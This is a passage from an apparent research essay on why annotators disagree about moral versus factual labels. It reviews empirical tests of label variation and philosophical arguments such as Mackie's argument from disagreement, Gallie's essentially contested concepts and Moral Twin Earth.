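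The study would use 200 annotators, 100 for each kind of instruction. If each person answered questions about 200 items, every item would get about 50 answers to each question under each kind of instruction, enough to see how people divide on a single item. Balagopalan and colleagues paid people about $24,000 to label 8,000 items 20 times under each of three conditions, so the cost of collecting the 120,000 answers needed here is manageable. The researchers would exclude people only for failing items with obvious answers, never for holding unusual views.

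Each annotator would answer the three questions in separate sessions, weeks apart and in random order, because asking them together could distort the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an older study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. They also cite experiments by Holyoak and others in which people changed their view of the facts to fit the verdict they were reaching.

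The simplest result in favour of the baseline argument would be that people disagree no more about the moral question than about the factual one on the random events. If they disagree more, the researchers could compare the moral answers of annotators who gave the same factual answer. If nearly everyone who thinks the sister read the message on purpose calls it wrong, and nearly everyone who thinks it was an accident excuses her, the moral disagreement would largely be about the facts. The argument would also be stronger if guidelines reduced both kinds of disagreement by about the same amount on the second set.

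The results would favour the opposing argument if moral disagreement remained among people who agree on the facts. Guidelines might still remove that disagreement, as they did for the Twitter posts, so after the last session, annotators who had worked under guidelines would say whether each one had led to the right answer. If the opposing argument is right, most would accept the factual guideline as a reasonable way to use the words "on purpose", while many would insist that the moral guideline had led them to condemn someone who did nothing wrong. If they objected just as often to the guideline about what is unwise, the obstacle would be evaluation in general. If they objected just as often to the factual guideline, the opposing argument would lose much of its support.

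## How to tell error, borderline cases and different standards apart

If annotators split evenly over whether the sister was wrong to read the message on the phone, some may have misread the story, some may find "wrong" hard to apply to a quick glance, and some may have stricter views about privacy than others. The votes would look the same in each case. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. Collecting more votes won't show why people differ, but researchers can try five other tests.

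### Test 1: ask the same person again

Asking annotators to label the same items again can help separate different standards from accidental errors and borderline cases. An annotator who clicked "dog" by accident for a picture of a cat will probably click "cat" the second time. People should also waver over borderline cases, because nothing about the category settles the answer. People who apply different standards should repeat their own answers and still disagree with each other. Relabeling doesn't reveal mistakes that come from ignorance, since someone who can't tell a sidewinder from other vipers will get it wrong both times.

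In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, and asked them again about a month later. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg conclude that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. But the students matched their own earlier answers considerably more often than they matched each other's, so some of them seem to have had different standards for what belongs in a category and kept to them.

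In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) ran the test on four common labelling tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 texts from each task twice, two weeks apart. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these texts. One task was inference, and another was deciding whether an expression refers to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not).

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the case that divided participants most, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time.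 They saw the case twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, among dozens of others and with the details rearranged. On average, a participant gave their own more common answer 86 percent of the time, compared with at least 99 percent on three cases where nearly everyone agreed.

| Question | Source | Two people disagree | A person disagrees with their own other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
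| Does this expression refer to anything? | Abercrombie and colleagues | 24% | 20% |
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Abercrombie and colleagues | 41% | 27% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | Abercrombie and colleagues | 36% | 31% |
| Is this post offensive? | Abercrombie and colleagues | 32% | 26% |
| Which patient should get the kidney? | Boerstler and colleagues | 50% | About 20% |

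The last figure is an estimate. If everyone gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time, two of a person's answers would differ 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some participants always gave the same answer and others changed theirs often, which brings the average down to about 20 percent.

If wavering explained all the disagreement, the last two columns would be equal, because a person's earlier answer would predict their answer today no better than a stranger's would. If stable standards explained all of it, the last column would be zero. The four labelling tasks are closer to the first case. People were no more consistent on the social questions, about offence and sentiment, than on the linguistic ones, although Abercrombie and colleagues had expected them to be. Of the four tasks, inference has the widest gap between the two columns, but 16 workers are too few to conclude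 much from that. A few careless workers can't explain the inconsistency, since every worker repeated between 67 and 82 percent of their labels.

The kidney case has a much wider gap, as expected if people ranked years of life and time on the waiting list differently. But the comparison favours the kidney case, because participants saw it so often that they may have remembered their answer or settled on a rule. Slips of the mouse account for little of the inconsistency in their answers, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They were less consistent on cases they found difficult.

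People can also feel sure of an answer and later change it. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for a sentence pair, but 83 percent of their responses contained only one. The paper interprets this as a sign that much of the variation is between people rather than within them. But workers in the two-week experiment changed 27 percent of their inference labels, so choosing a single label is weak evidence that an annotator would choose it again.

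Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to classify individual items by whether people agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. An item would be subjective if people disagreed only with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagreed with themselves. To check this, two researchers read the items and classified each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relation to the two kinds of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so either the scheme or the check could be at fault.

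In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people read six stories in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five, and rate on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. About a week later, the participants rated the same stories with the characters' names changed. Of the ratings, 49 percent changed and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so few of them can have been small shifts across the midpoint.

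Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that such changes are hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons. This makes it less likely that these people had thought about the stories during the week and corrected a mistake. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were also about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality, so the instability isn't limited to extreme stories.

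Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments about the same act can't both be correct. Every reversal therefore involves an error at one time or the other, provided that each act is definitely right or definitely wrong. If some dilemmas are borderline, a person who reverses on one may have made no mistake either time. A person may also hold two standards, such as saving as many lives as possible and never killing, and give more weight to one on Monday and the other on Friday. Asking again can't distinguish that person from someone who faces a borderline case.

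**Taking out each person's inconsistency.** One can also ask how much disagreement would remain if everyone always gave their usual answer. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated this for a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. It contains about 100,000 repeated labels. Let *f* be the chance that a person departs from their usual answer. Two of that person's answers differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so

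self-disagreement = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

On comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which gives *f* = 0.177. Now take a comment that six annotators called toxic and four did not. If *t* is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", the observed share consists of those people when they answer as usual and everyone else when they don't:

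0.60 = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

*t* = (0.60 − 0.177) / (1 − 2 × 0.177) = 0.65

Removing people's inconsistency changes the 60–40 split to 65–35, which lowers pairwise disagreement only from 0.48 to about 0.45. The drop is small, even though people contradicted themselves often, because inconsistency hides differences as well as creating them. When someone who usually says "toxic" answers "not toxic", they agree by accident with people who usually say "not toxic".

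The method assumes that everyone has a usual answer. If people answered a perfectly borderline comment as if tossing a coin, *f* would be 0.5 and the formula would divide zero by zero. The method can therefore separate passing inconsistency from settled opinion, but it can't handle a comment on which nobody has a settled opinion.

Gordon and colleagues calculated what share of people would accept the most popular label for each item, before and after removing inconsistency. The share rose from 98.7 to 99.7 percent for the meaning of ambiguous words and from 90.1 to 91.1 percent for the photographs in CIFAR-10H. (The starting figure for photographs is puzzling, because 95 percent of those judgements matched the official label, and the most popular label must match at least as many.) For whether a web page contains adult material, the share barely moved, from 79.1 to 79.5 percent. For the credibility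 of news articles, it rose from 49.1 to 62.6 percent but was still the lowest of the four. Credibility is at least partly a factual matter, so stable disagreement is not confined to moral questions. But nobody labelled the same item twice in the word, photograph and credibility datasets, so Gordon and colleagues had to estimate inconsistency from how well each person's answers fitted patterns across annotators.

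### Test 2: let annotators discuss

Someone who has misread a story should change their answer when another person points to the line they missed. Two people discussing whether a toy gun is a gun may find that they disagree only about the word, and settle on a convention. People with different standards may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Errors and borderline cases can both end in agreement, so it is worth recording why people changed their answers.

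Discussion has exposed factual errors. Members of the ImageNet panel changed their votes when a colleague noticed evidence they had missed, and the annotators studied by Weber-Genzel and colleagues rejected some of their own answers to inference questions after reading everyone's reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after reading a strong argument against it, or after realising that a judgment conflicted with a general principle they accepted. Someone who notices such a conflict has found a mistake by their own standard. These experiments don't show how much of a group's disagreement would disappear if its members talked.

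Agreement after a discussion can also be superficial. Gordon and colleagues warn that aggressive attempts to resolve disagreement during labelling may hide it. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking everyone to label the item again in private, first straight after the discussion and then some weeks later. Annotators who recognised a mistake should keep their new answer, while those who agreed out of politeness might return to their old one.

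### Test 3: bring in experts

Expertise should remove errors that come from ignorance, as it did when wildlife specialists corrected ImageNet's labels for ferrets and foxes. Experts can't find the right answer to a borderline case, though they may agree on an answer because they have all learned the same convention. When people hold different standards, training will make them agree only if it teaches them all the same standard.

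The comparison of students and experts in *The Moralization Corpus* shows how hard it is to interpret an effect of expertise. Becker and colleagues gave all five annotators the same detailed written instructions. The two students had a few months' experience with the project. The experts were two doctoral researchers with more than a year's experience and the project leader, who had more than two years'. The experts marked more passages as moralising than the students did. The students may have made errors by missing demands that the text only implies, or they may have applied a different standard by understanding "moralising" in its everyday sense.

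A second look also changed the experts' labels, which points to errors or borderline passages even among people who knew the definition best. The project's reference labels, which came from several rounds of annotation and review, counted about half of the passages as moralising, but the experts classed only 38 percent that way when they judged the same passages afresh. Three experts had earlier reviewed test-set passages that the project had classed as neutral, and they found 278 more cases of moralising.

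These annotators don't count as moral experts either. They were good at recognising when a text uses a moral value to support a demand, but someone could be excellent at that and still have poor judgment about what to do.

Gordon and colleagues review work on tasks that are closer to judging conduct. The experienced moderators of one Reddit forum disagreed about 29 percent of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46 on comments that two of them judged. In research on hate speech, feminist and antiracist activists labelled posts differently from each other and from amateurs. If expertise only removed errors, the two groups of activists should have given more similar labels. They may instead have learned to notice different things, or hold different views about what counts as hateful.

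To run the test properly on moral judgments, researchers would need a way to identify moral experts that doesn't depend on the researchers agreeing with them. They can check a wildlife specialist's answer against the photographer's records. They have no such record of whether keeping quiet about a fortune wrongs a partner. They could recruit moral philosophers, who have practice in spotting bad arguments, but philosophers belong to rival schools. If philosophers from one school agreed with one another more than members of the public do, this could be because they know more or because they had the same teachers.

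### Test 4: predict the label from who the annotator is

If annotators disagree only because of random slips, information about who supplied each label is of little use to a program, except to show which annotators are more careless. The same is true if everybody wavers over the same borderline cases. But a person's standards should show up repeatedly in their answers, so a program that takes them into account should predict that person's next answer better. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that annotators may disagree systematically about emotion, aggression and hate speech because of their values, and they test models that treat each annotator separately.

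Ren and colleagues did the same for the 23 people who looked for moral concerns in tweets. For each concern, such as care, a program predicted whether a given annotator thought the tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. A language model that saw only the tweet had an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. The score rose to 66.8 when they added three numbers for each annotator, one for how much that person leaned towards each label. Finally, they let the program learn how each annotator responded to 256 features of the text, and the score rose to 72.8. The improvement was greatest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9.

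Much of the first gain may only reflect how readily someone marks a tweet as moral, because each annotator's rate of using each label worked about as well as the learned numbers. The further gain of six points came from letting annotators react differently to the same text. General strictness doesn't fully explain the differences, since two annotators with similar leanings on care had opposite leanings on fairness.

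Factual labels pass this test too, as the competition on predicting individual annotators' inference labels showed. But annotators can also be predictable because they repeat the same mistake. One annotator kept marking the Norwegian verb "to be" as an ordinary verb, against the manual, which would be easy to predict but was an error. To tell such a habit from a different standard, one has to show annotators the rule and see whether they withdraw the label.

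These studies usually identify annotators only by a number. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether people with similar views labelled alike. They cite research from 2025 in which models given information about the annotator gained mostly from learning the habits of particular people, and less from what members of a demographic group have in common. If age or nationality predicts labels poorly, that is therefore weak evidence against different standards, because two people of the same age and nationality can hold very different standards.

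*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) studied how to predict which arguments will divide people over the values behind them. For example, one argument for a multi-party political system is that it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with equal opportunities for everyone, and another with achievement and personal security. The researchers used eight values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common.

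The first approach was to train models to predict each annotator's labels and flag an argument as disputed when the predictions differed. This gave F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than the 0.51 from flagging arguments at random. The models missed at least 60 percent of the disputed cases, presumably because their predictions for different annotators were too similar. Models trained to predict disagreement directly from the text scored up to 0.80.

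The comparison isn't quite even, because Homayounirad and colleagues could balance the training data only for the direct method, by adding paraphrases of the rarer cases. Still, random slips wouldn't be so easy to predict from the text, so something about the arguments themselves must lead people to give different answers. It could be vague wording, which would make the arguments borderline, or a topic on which people's priorities differ, and we can't tell which from the score. The other method's poor results don't rule out stable standards, since the program may have had too little data to learn them.

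### Test 5: tell people that others disagree

A person who has overlooked something should reconsider on learning that nearly everyone else chose another label. An even split over a borderline case should make people less sure of their own answer. People who knowingly apply an unpopular standard have the least reason to change their answer, because they already know that others don't share it. But anyone may switch to the majority's label just to fit in.

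Chen and colleagues tried this with their 135 dilemmas from Reddit. The 2,159 participants each read two dilemmas, said whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw how the forum's readers had split, while a control group sorted the dilemma by topic. Everyone then answered both questions again. Chen and colleagues call a judgment "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3 percent of judgments in the control group and 15.9 percent in the group that saw the split.

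Participants who learned that most readers disagreed with them weakened their judgments 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for those who learned that most agreed. So in almost three quarters of cases, people in the minority kept their verdict and lost no confidence. If most of them had misread the story, more of them would probably have had second thoughts. But some may have ignored the information because they didn't trust Reddit. One participant who didn't weaken their judgment wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

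The display also made some people more confident. Among judgments that had room to strengthen, 25.9 percent became stronger after participants saw the split, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group. This was more common among participants in the majority. Learning that others agree is a poor reason to become more confident if everyone is applying the same questionable standard.

Another group saw both the split and the share of readers on each side who sounded certain. People weakened their judgments less often when readers on their own side sounded certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear separate effect. This suggests that participants were looking for support rather than treating other people's verdicts as evidence, since confident opponents may know something too.

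With factual questions, researchers can also check whether the people who changed their answers became more accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which showing people the size and confidence of each group could improve their factual judgments. The Reddit dilemmas have no accepted answer, so a person who gives way to the majority may be correcting an error or abandoning a good judgment.

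The closest result for photographs is that ImageNet annotators revised about half of their disputed labels after seeing alternatives, compared with 27 percent for moral minorities. These figures are not directly comparable, because the annotators looked at the picture again and considered a particular alternative, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants learned only how many people disagreed. A fair comparison would show people the same kind of split for photographs and moral questions, and give them the same chance to look again.

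### Using the tests together

Each test can mislead, so the best evidence is a pattern across several. Suppose an annotator says that the sister did wrong, gives the same answer a month later, doesn't change it after hearing that she only glanced at the screen, and is strict about privacy in other stories. That annotator almost certainly has a standard. If the annotator goes back and forth, sees reasons for both answers and is no more predictable than anyone else, the case is probably borderline. An annotator who permanently abandons the answer after learning that the sister had permission was missing a fact.

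Researchers have mostly run these tests on different people and items, so no such pattern is available for moral labels as a whole. In the table below, "gap" means that no study described above ran the test on that kind of label, though others may have.

| Test | Photographs and everyday categories | Sentences and other texts | Moral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | People waver over bookends but match themselves more than each other | People change 27% of inference labels in two weeks | 14% of ratings of sacrificial dilemmas cross the midpoint in a week |
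| Let people discuss | Panel members change their votes when others point out evidence | Annotators reject 11% of their own answers after reading all the reasons | Gap for group discussion, though arguments sometimes change individual minds |
| Bring in experts | Wildlife experts reject 12% of labels | Linguists still disagree about some parts of speech | Experts find more moralising than students do; gap for moral experts judging conduct |
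| Predict from the annotator | Gap | Error of 12% for inference, against 35% for the baseline | F1 rises from 62.6 to 72.8 for moral concerns in tweets |
| Tell people that others disagree | Annotators revise about half of disputed labels after seeing alternatives; gap for showing the split | Gap | 15.9% of judgments weaken, against 5.3% in the control group |

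## Do moral labels differ in kind or in degree?

Annotators apply stable, conflicting standards to some moral items and to some sentence pairs, so testing whether they give the same answers when asked again can't show whether the two conflicts are of the same sort. Moral labels differ in kind only if some disagreements about them have a source that disagreements about factual labels lack. Philosophers have long proposed such sources, although most were debating moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or does.

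Whether there are moral truths and whether moral labels differ in kind from other labels are questions that can have different answers. If there are moral truths, but people find them by a kind of reasoning that sorting photographs never requires, then moral labels would have their own source of disagreement even if every item had a right answer. If there are no moral truths, people might still disagree about how to label quarrels mainly because of slips, vague words and conflicting criteria, as they do when labelling sentences. We therefore need a further step to get from an argument against moral realism to any conclusion about labels.

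### Ways of life and full information

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) makes the best-known argument from disagreement against moral truths. The argument has four steps, going by the passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021).

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and moral beliefs differ between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that moral beliefs reflect ways of life. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
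3. Scientific disagreements have another explanation, which is that people speculate on inadequate evidence.
4. So moral beliefs are probably not perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values.

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, replies that other explanations are easy to find, since moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and many find it hard to imagine being in someone else's position. Enoch doesn't think ignorance of ordinary facts can explain all the disagreement, and doubts that a Nazi who learned more about the physiology of pain would come to support human rights.

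Above all, people's interests influence their moral judgments. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Enoch points out that even if they are right, it is easy to explain why nearly everyone rejects the idea, because accepting it would mean either giving up most of one's belongings or thinking oneself a terrible person. Mathematicians seldom have so much at stake in a conjecture. Disagreement about a factual question also grows when religious or economic interests depend on the answer, as with creationism.

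The appeal to self-interest is enough to block Mackie's conclusion, but it explains less about labelled data, because annotators usually judge cases about strangers. The people who decided which of two patients should get a kidney gained nothing from either answer, and they still split almost evenly on the hardest case. Interests could still affect answers indirectly, if people side with whoever resembles them, but that would need evidence.

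Mackie's argument fails at the third step when applied to labels. Better evidence settles many scientific disputes, but people's factual labels can also reflect how they live. British and American annotators may label the same polecat differently because they grew up with different uses of "weasel". The argument gives no reason to think that upbringing affects moral labels in an entirely different way.

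John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) looked for an actual moral disagreement that would persist even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. They drew on Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett's research into why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute the difference to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a family's cattle from thieves. Northerners and Southerners don't seem to disagree about any fact that would explain their moral disagreement, so Doris and Plakias think the disagreement would probably survive full information.

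The best reply is in David Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), which argues that people need to reflect systematically as well as know the facts, adjusting their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Cohen and Nisbett's evidence doesn't show that the difference over insults would survive such reflection. Doris and Plakias accept that their case is tentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking. Some regard the influence of emotion as a distortion, for instance, while others think emotions can help.

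So some moral disagreement would plausibly survive full information, though this is unproved. Even if it does, moral labels might differ from factual ones only in degree, because some disagreements about factual labels, such as the one over the toy gun, would survive full information too.

### Clashing attitudes and faultless disagreement

Charles Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) proposes a source of moral disagreement that might be absent from disagreement over factual labels. Two friends choosing a restaurant may agree on every fact about the options, but if one wants music and the other wants quiet, they can't both have what they want. Stevenson calls this a disagreement in attitude, as opposed to one in belief, and thinks that moral disputes typically involve it. An annotator who condemns an act is against acts of that kind and wants others to be against them too, whereas an annotator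 who labels a photograph "dog" usually isn't for or against anything.

This would explain why people can follow a guideline that counts the silence as acceptable and still object to it, since the guideline determines which label they choose but doesn't change what they are against. But realists have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. They can agree that attitudes usually accompany moral beliefs but insist that the beliefs conflict too. Someone who labels a mushroom "poisonous" will be against eating it, and nobody concludes that the label merely expresses an attitude.

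Whether Stevenson's argument works depends on how strong its main premise is. If attitudes merely accompany moral judgements, then moral and factual labels differ in degree, because attitudes accompany some factual labels too. If moral judgements consist of attitudes, the labels differ in kind, but observing that people disagree is not enough to establish this.

Max Kölbel (2003) and John MacFarlane (2014) discuss another possibility, faultless disagreement, in which one person accepts a claim, another rejects it, and neither has made a mistake. Taste is the usual example. If you say roller coasters are fun and I say they aren't, we seem to disagree, but it would be odd to say that one of us is wrong.

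On a simple theory, "roller coasters are fun" means "I enjoy roller coasters". If you say they are fun and I deny it, neither of us need be mistaken, but we don't disagree either, since we can both be right about what we enjoy. The relativists discussed here say instead that one of us accepts and the other rejects the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's moral example, Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. On this view, Jane's belief is true by her standards and false by Eric's.

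The claim that neither Jane nor Eric is at fault is hard to maintain, because anyone who assesses their dispute has to use some set of standards, and by any one set, at most one of them is right. Jane can grant that Eric has reasoned perfectly from his own standards, but not that his answer is as true as hers. An annotator could say much the same about a colleague with a stricter idea of when one sentence follows from another. The theory is coherent and may describe some moral disagreements, but it fits disagreements about taste, and perhaps about inference, equally well, so it doesn't separate moral labels from all others.

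### Testing "fair" and "cup"

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argues that people will never stop disagreeing about how to use certain words, and that they needn't be confused or unreasonable to do so. Gallie imagines a sport, something like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, others on height or spin. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters think that their team does. At any time one team has the most supporters, and everyone can see which one it is, but the others don't accept that it therefore plays best. (A majority label has the same weakness if the annotators hold different standards.)

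Gallie lists seven conditions. The first four are necessary for a concept to be essentially contested, and the fifth completes the definition. The last two are meant to distinguish one contested concept from two concepts that people have confused because they share a word. The table applies all seven to "fair" and "cup".

| Gallie's condition | "Fair" | "Cup" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The word credits something with value | Yes | No, since a terrible cup is still a cup |
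| 2. What it describes has several parts or aspects | Yes: effort, need and prior agreement can all affect whether pay is fair | In a way: shape, size, handle and use all count |
| 3. People can rank these differently | Yes: some put merit first and others need | In a way: some may go by shape and others by use |
| 4. New circumstances can change what deserves the word, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: people had to work out what is fair when couples began to share paid work | Barely: new materials and designs appear, but they seldom change anyone's idea of a cup |
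| 5. People know that others use the word differently, and defend their own use | Often | Hardly ever |
| 6. The rival uses come from an original example that all sides respect | Doubtful | No |
| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop what was good in the original | Possibly | No |

The column for "fair" draws on Gallie's account of social justice. On one view, justice means that people get what they have earned, and on another, that people cooperate to produce what everyone needs and share it so that all who take part can live well. Gallie points out that parents teach children both ideas, sometimes encouraging them to show what they can do and sometimes telling them to help the family.

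In a footnote, Gallie suspects that no purely factual concept meets conditions two to four. "Cup" comes closer to meeting them than one might expect. The linguist William Labov (1973) showed people drawings of containers and found that they switched from "cup" to "bowl" as the containers became wider, and did so sooner if they imagined food inside. People therefore weigh shape against use, much as they weigh merit against need, but they don't fight about the label because they don't care which word is used. Gallie similarly argues that it would be absurd to prefer one classification of the facts to an equally good one, unless the choice could persuade people to value something.

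The most serious objection concerns Gallie's sixth condition, that the rival uses of a concept develop a common original. If people who put merit first and people who put need first aren't doing this, they may have two concepts. Researchers could then replace "fair" with two labels, "deserved" and "meets people's needs", and annotators might agree on both. Gallie needs a shared original to rule this out, and it is hard to say what that original would be for "fair". He concedes that none of his real examples meets all seven conditions precisely.

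Even so, Gallie's argument makes it plausible that some disputes last because people value what they are arguing about. But it doesn't separate moral labels from factual ones. His examples also include art and democracy, and he doesn't settle whether "duty" and the most general moral use of "good" are contested. He notes that almost everyone admires a great act of self-sacrifice, whereas calling someone a good husband invites the answer "but...". By this account, a dataset that asks whether conduct was fair could contain more lasting disagreement than one that asks whether the same conduct was wrong.

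### Vague words and natural kinds

The argument that moral labels differ in degree starts from the fact that nearly every word is vague. A cup doesn't become a bowl at an exact width, and keeping a friend waiting doesn't become inconsiderate after an exact number of minutes. Some realists, including Brink, add that certain moral questions may have no right answer, so disagreement about them is not evidence that other moral questions lack one.

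Enoch is also a realist but doubts that vagueness can explain much moral disagreement. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who think it definitely permissible and people who think it definitely impermissible are both mistaken, which leaves two errors to explain instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry, that the moral questions that look vague aren't generally those on which competent people disagree most fiercely. If a question had no answer, such people would probably notice and stop being confident about it.

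The labelling evidence supports the same conclusion. People should waver between answers when a case is borderline, but participants in the kidney study mostly repeated their own answers while disagreeing with one another. So vagueness is a source of disagreement about both moral and factual labels, as the difference-in-degree view requires, but that view needs something else to explain why people stick to their answers.

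Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) argues that "good" refers in the same way as "water" or "gold". People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about H₂O. On Boyd's theory, the word referred to H₂O all along because that substance regulated their use of it. They could talk about water without knowing its nature, provided they had some tendency to apply the word correctly. Similarly, "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of it, even if we don't know what that property is and often misapply the word.

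If Boyd is right, most people could be wrong about what is good, just as most people would misidentify a sidewinder. Many moral disagreements would come from ignorance, and further inquiry should reduce them. Moral labels would then differ from other labels in degree. But the theory depends on the same property regulating everyone's use of "good", and the best-known objection to it concerns the case where different properties regulate different people's use.

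### Moral Twin Earth

The objection adapts a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the clear liquid in lakes and taps is XYZ, a substance different from H₂O, and people there call it "water". If we say that water is H₂O and they say that it isn't, we don't disagree, because their word refers to XYZ.

The same would happen with photographs. Suppose that on another planet "cat" is the word for ferrets. An annotator from that planet labels a picture of a ferret "cat", and one from Earth doesn't. They mean different things by the word, and once they learn this, they have nothing left to argue about.

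Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1991) imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge what others have done, but where something different regulates the use of these words. For example, "right" might track whatever produces the most happiness on Earth, and obedience to certain duties on Moral Twin Earth. An Earthling says that it is sometimes right to lie to make people happy, and a Twin Earthling says that it never is.

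1. On Boyd's theory, the two planets' words refer to different properties.
2. If so, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling can both be right, and their dispute is no more real than the one about the ferret.
3. But they do seem to disagree about whether to tell such lies.
4. So "right" doesn't get its meaning in the way that "water" does.

**Does a label distribution have one target?** Suppose that 60 percent of the annotators come from Earth and 40 percent from the other planet, and that each person departs from local usage 5 percent of the time. For the photograph of the ferret,

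share who choose "cat" = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41

pairwise disagreement = 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.48

On each planet, pairwise disagreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. The figures would be the same if the item were a lie told out of kindness and the label were "wrong".

The annotators who labeled the ferret answered two different questions, so the distribution has two targets, and 41 percent isn't the answer to any question about the animal. Researchers should separate the two planets' labels and store one for each language. They would lose nothing by doing this, because a machine that knows which language it is using can get both labels right.

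They could separate the labels for the lie too, and each group would again be nearly unanimous. But if Horgan and Timmons are right, the annotators were all answering the same question, whether to condemn the lie, and separating the labels would hide that they gave opposite answers. A machine deciding whether to lie would still need to choose between those answers.

People who condemn different things aren't just using the same words with different meanings. This supports the baseline argument because it makes sense to pool their votes, but it also weakens the argument because researchers can't remove the conflict by stipulating what a word means, as they did when they treated laptops and notebooks as equivalent.

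Critics have questioned whether the disagreement is real. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the Moral Twin Earth story leaves out too much and loses its force when someone fills in the details. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes a blunter reply, that the two sides don't disagree, even if our intuition is that they do. That is hard to believe if two people from opposite sides would have to decide together whether to tell a particular lie.

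Other realists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that moral words get their reference from their role in deciding what to do. People on both planets use "right" in that role, so the word can refer to the same thing on both. This defends realism, but if the theory holds only for moral words, then "wrong" and "cat" get their reference in different ways. Horgan and Timmons's argument therefore weakens Boyd's comparison with water, but it doesn't show that the disputed question has no right answer.

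### Arguing about how to use a word

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people can genuinely disagree even if they mean different things by their words. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, might taste the same chilli, and Oscar might say that it is spicy while Callie says that it isn't. Both know exactly how it tastes, and each is right by their own threshold for "spicy". They still disagree about where to set the threshold, which matters because people in kitchens stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue for their preferred use of a word by using it that way.

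Another of their examples comes from sports radio, where people argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. They differed over whether "athlete" should include animals, probably because they disagreed about which creatures deserve that sort of honour.

Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the dispute about lying could be of the same kind. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling mean different things by "right", but each wants their own concept to guide how people live. If so, they really disagree even though they don't share a meaning, which removes the third step's threat to Boyd.

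People also argue about how to use words for factual categories. People who know the size and orbit of Pluto argue about whether it is a planet, and people who know where Missouri is argue about whether it is in the Midwest. Two groups who used "cat" for different animals might argue too if the government began paying for cats' vaccinations. So if moral disagreement is negotiation about words, disagreement over factual labels can have the same source, and the difference is again one of degree.

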